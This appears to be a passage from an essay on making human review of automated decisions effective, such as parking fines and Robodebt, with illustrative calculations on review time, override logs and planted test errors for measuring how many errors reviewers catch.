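The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. It adds, citing a 2017 paper by Cummings on aviation, that time pressure can make automation bias worse. This supports limiting caseloads in general, but neither the EDPS nor the ICO gives a safe number of cases per hour. An authority would have to find that number by testing its own reviewers.

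Suppose a fines office tries three speeds on a month's 10,000 proposed fines, of which 100 are wrong. The detection rates here are invented:

| Time per case | Hours of review | Wrong fines caught | Extra hours for each extra wrong fine caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 28 | 30 | – |
| 30 seconds | 83 | 60 | 1.9 |
| 60 seconds | 167 | 65 | 17 |

If an hour of review costs €40, lengthening each review from 10 to 30 seconds costs about €74 per additional driver spared a mistaken fine, which is less than the fine in most Dutch municipalities. Going from 30 to 60 seconds costs almost €670 per additional driver. By then, most of the remaining errors can't be seen in the photograph, and the office would do better to spend the money on sending someone to the street or phoning the driver.

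Removing time limits is not enough to make reviewers take longer. The Dutch reviewers who judged dozens of parking images a minute had no official limit. Targets can also make reviewers rush even when they are allowed plenty of time. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had declared and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, under internal policies and targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

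Time stamps offer a partial check. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look through them for signs of inattention. An official who approved 200 fines in 10 minutes averaged three seconds on each and cannot have read much. But a five-minute gap doesn't show that she was reading, since she may have been doing something else. Locking the approval button for 30 seconds has the same weakness, and would annoy reviewers who can see at once that a driver has a phone at his ear.

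An authority can also give reviewers more time for each case by sending them fewer cases. The EDPS wants systems to detect cases they are not equipped to handle and pass them to a person, such as a benefit claim where the income records conflict with the declared income. It warns that systems will do this only if designers build it in. German banks' traffic-light systems save time in a similar way, but any mistakes among the red cases go unreviewed.

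### Authority: freedom to depart and a separate officer for disputes

Reviewers who have the power to change a decision may still have reason not to use it. In 2019, the ICO advised that reviewers must be confident they would not be penalised for overriding a system, as reported in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The EDPS gives similar advice. An organisation could promise in writing, for example, that nobody will be disciplined for a mistaken override made in good faith, though it would lose an easy way of restraining careless staff. The advice follows naturally from research on blame, but neither regulator supports it with a trial that compares protected reviewers with unprotected ones.

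When someone contests a decision, a different officer can look at the case afresh. She didn't approve the decision, so she has no mistake of her own to defend. She may also have new evidence, because the person affected can now respond. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to give the reviewer of a contested automated decision all the data the system used, and to require her to consider any evidence the person has sent. The organisation must normally respond within a month, and can take two more if the request is complex.

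The ICO asks for a suitably qualified reviewer but does not insist on a separate one. A parking case has already had a human reviewer who could be replaced, unlike a fully automated decision. The argument for using a new person seems strong, though it also rests on advice.

A separate officer is cheap because few people object. In the nine Dutch municipalities there were about two objections for every 11 fines. If each objection took 20 minutes at €40 an hour, the cost would be about €2.40 per fine issued. Most of the burden falls on the driver, who has to notice the mistake and write the letter. EPIC complains that the ICO underestimates the time and resources people spend fighting wrong decisions.

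An authority can protect people who never object by having two reviewers examine every case. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither knows what the other decided. In a sequential check, the first reviewer's decision can anchor the second reviewer just as the algorithm's proposal can anchor the first. In a parallel check, if each reviewer catches 60% of errors independently and either can cancel the fine, together they catch 84%. If each also cancels 1% of correct fines, together they cancel almost 2%. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, though they worked together rather than independently and had other tasks to do. Parallel review doubles the labour, so it suits a prison sentence or a mortgage better than a parking fine.

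### Incentive: reasons for agreeing and records of overrides

If only departures from a proposal require reasons, agreeing is the easier choice. The EDPS risks creating this imbalance by suggesting that reviewers might have to explain their decision when they reject an output. An authority could instead require a short reason for every decision. In the earlier model of the reviewer's decision, this would remove the difference in paperwork, and the certainty she needs before departing from a proposal would fall from about 73% to 67%. She would still fear blame for a mistaken departure.

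The ICO comes closer to equal treatment by advising organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. It does not say how detailed the record should be, and neither authority cites a test of reasons for agreement. If each reason took 20 seconds to write, giving reasons for 10,000 fines a month would take about 56 hours. Staff would soon settle on a phrase that fits every case, such as "evidence reviewed and sufficient".

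Asking reviewers for a fact instead of a justification would help. A note such as "Blue Ford, plate matches, no permit behind the windscreen" takes no longer to write, and an auditor can compare it with the photograph. A court could ask the judge to name the circumstance that mattered most to the sentence, whether or not the sentence follows the algorithm's proposal. To save time, the software could require full reasons in a random 5% of cases, chosen after the reviewer has decided, so that she never knows in advance which decisions she will have to explain.

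Records of overrides let an authority look for patterns. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show whether the officers changed the right 5%. A useful log would contain the original proposal, any change to the inputs, the reviewer's first judgement if she made one, the time she took, her decision and reason, and whatever the authority later learned about the case. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision can rarely prove automation bias, so the authority would need to keep such records for a long time. It would therefore store a good deal of personal data about both the reviewers and the people they judge.

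How managers use the log matters as much as what it contains. The ICO advised in 2019 that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed its outputs. A reviewer can protect herself by rejecting a few proposals at random if managers look only at the rate of agreement, or by never overriding the system if they treat each override as a problem to explain. Careful work does not protect her in either case, because the managers have not checked which proposals were wrong.

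### Planting known errors

An authority can check whether reviewers catch errors by planting some of its own. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts realistic but fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep reviewers alert, because attention fades when errors are rare. It gives no detection rates, so the benefit for reviewers of fines or loans remains to be tested. Even if planted errors do not improve review, an authority can still use them to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

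Suppose a city's reviewers check 10,000 proposed fines a month. The audit office adds 200 cases that it knows to be wrong, made from old fines that the city cancelled after an objection. Reviewers catch 120 of them, so the detection rate is 60%. With 200 cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07,

so the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. If 1% of the real proposals are wrong, there are 100 wrong ones. Reviewers stop about 60, and about 40 wrong fines still go out. The margin of error alone puts that number anywhere from 33 to 47.

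The city can estimate the 1% by re-examining all the real proposals that reviewers cancelled, which are few. If they cancelled 120 and 60 of those were wrong, then those 60 are about 60% of all the errors, which again gives a total of about 100. The reviewers also cancelled 60 correct fines, so they created as many errors as they corrected. The detection rate alone would not reveal this. The city might still prefer this result to no review if it minds wrongful fines more than missed ones.

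The test takes less than two hours of reviewers' time a month, at 30 seconds per planted case, plus the time needed to prepare the cases. The audit office must keep a list of the planted cases and make sure that the 80 the reviewers missed do not lead to real fines.

All of this assumes that reviewers treat planted cases like real ones, and that the planted errors resemble the real ones. The same result of 120 out of 200 can hide much worse review if either assumption fails:

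| | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Wrong fines sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 | 40 |
| Reviewers recognise half the planted cases | 120 of 200 | 20 of 100 | 80 |
| Planted errors are easier than real ones | 120 of 200 | 42 of 100 | 58 |

In the second row, reviewers have learned to recognize 100 of the 200 planted cases as planted, perhaps because the photographs show last winter's snow. They catch all of those but only 20 of the other 100, so their true detection rate is 20%. Instant feedback, like that given to airport screeners, makes it easier to learn which cases are planted. An authority that wants to measure how many errors reviewers catch should therefore wait until the end of the month to tell them how they did.

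In the third row, half the planted errors are misread number plates and half are overlooked disabled permits. Reviewers catch 90% of the plate errors and 30% of the permit errors, but 80 of the 100 real errors involve permits. The audit office can correct for this mismatch if it reports the two rates separately and knows how common each kind of error is. It could learn how common they are by contacting a sample of drivers who paid without objecting.

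Planted errors also raise the share of wrong cases from 1% to about 3% (300 of 10,200), and reviewers who see errors more often may pay more attention. That is welcome, but the rate at which they catch errors during the test may not last if the city stops it.

The test also cannot measure individual reviewers' performance quickly. If ten people share the work, each sees 20 planted cases a month, and a result of 12 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. After a year the margin is about six points, which is small enough to identify someone who needs training. Until then, rewards or punishments based on monthly results would depend mostly on luck.

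Some errors cannot be planted in the test. The audit office can plant a photograph of a visible permit, but not the case of a driver who was inside a shop making a delivery, because the photograph would look the same as one of a driver who had not paid. Lenders could plant applications with a forged payslip or a namesake's debt, but not a reliable borrower with a wrongly low score, because nobody knows in advance who will repay. A court could put mistakes about a defendant's criminal record into practice files for judges, but it could not mark a judge right or wrong for rejecting a risk score, because the score is a forecast and there is no correct answer to check the decision against.
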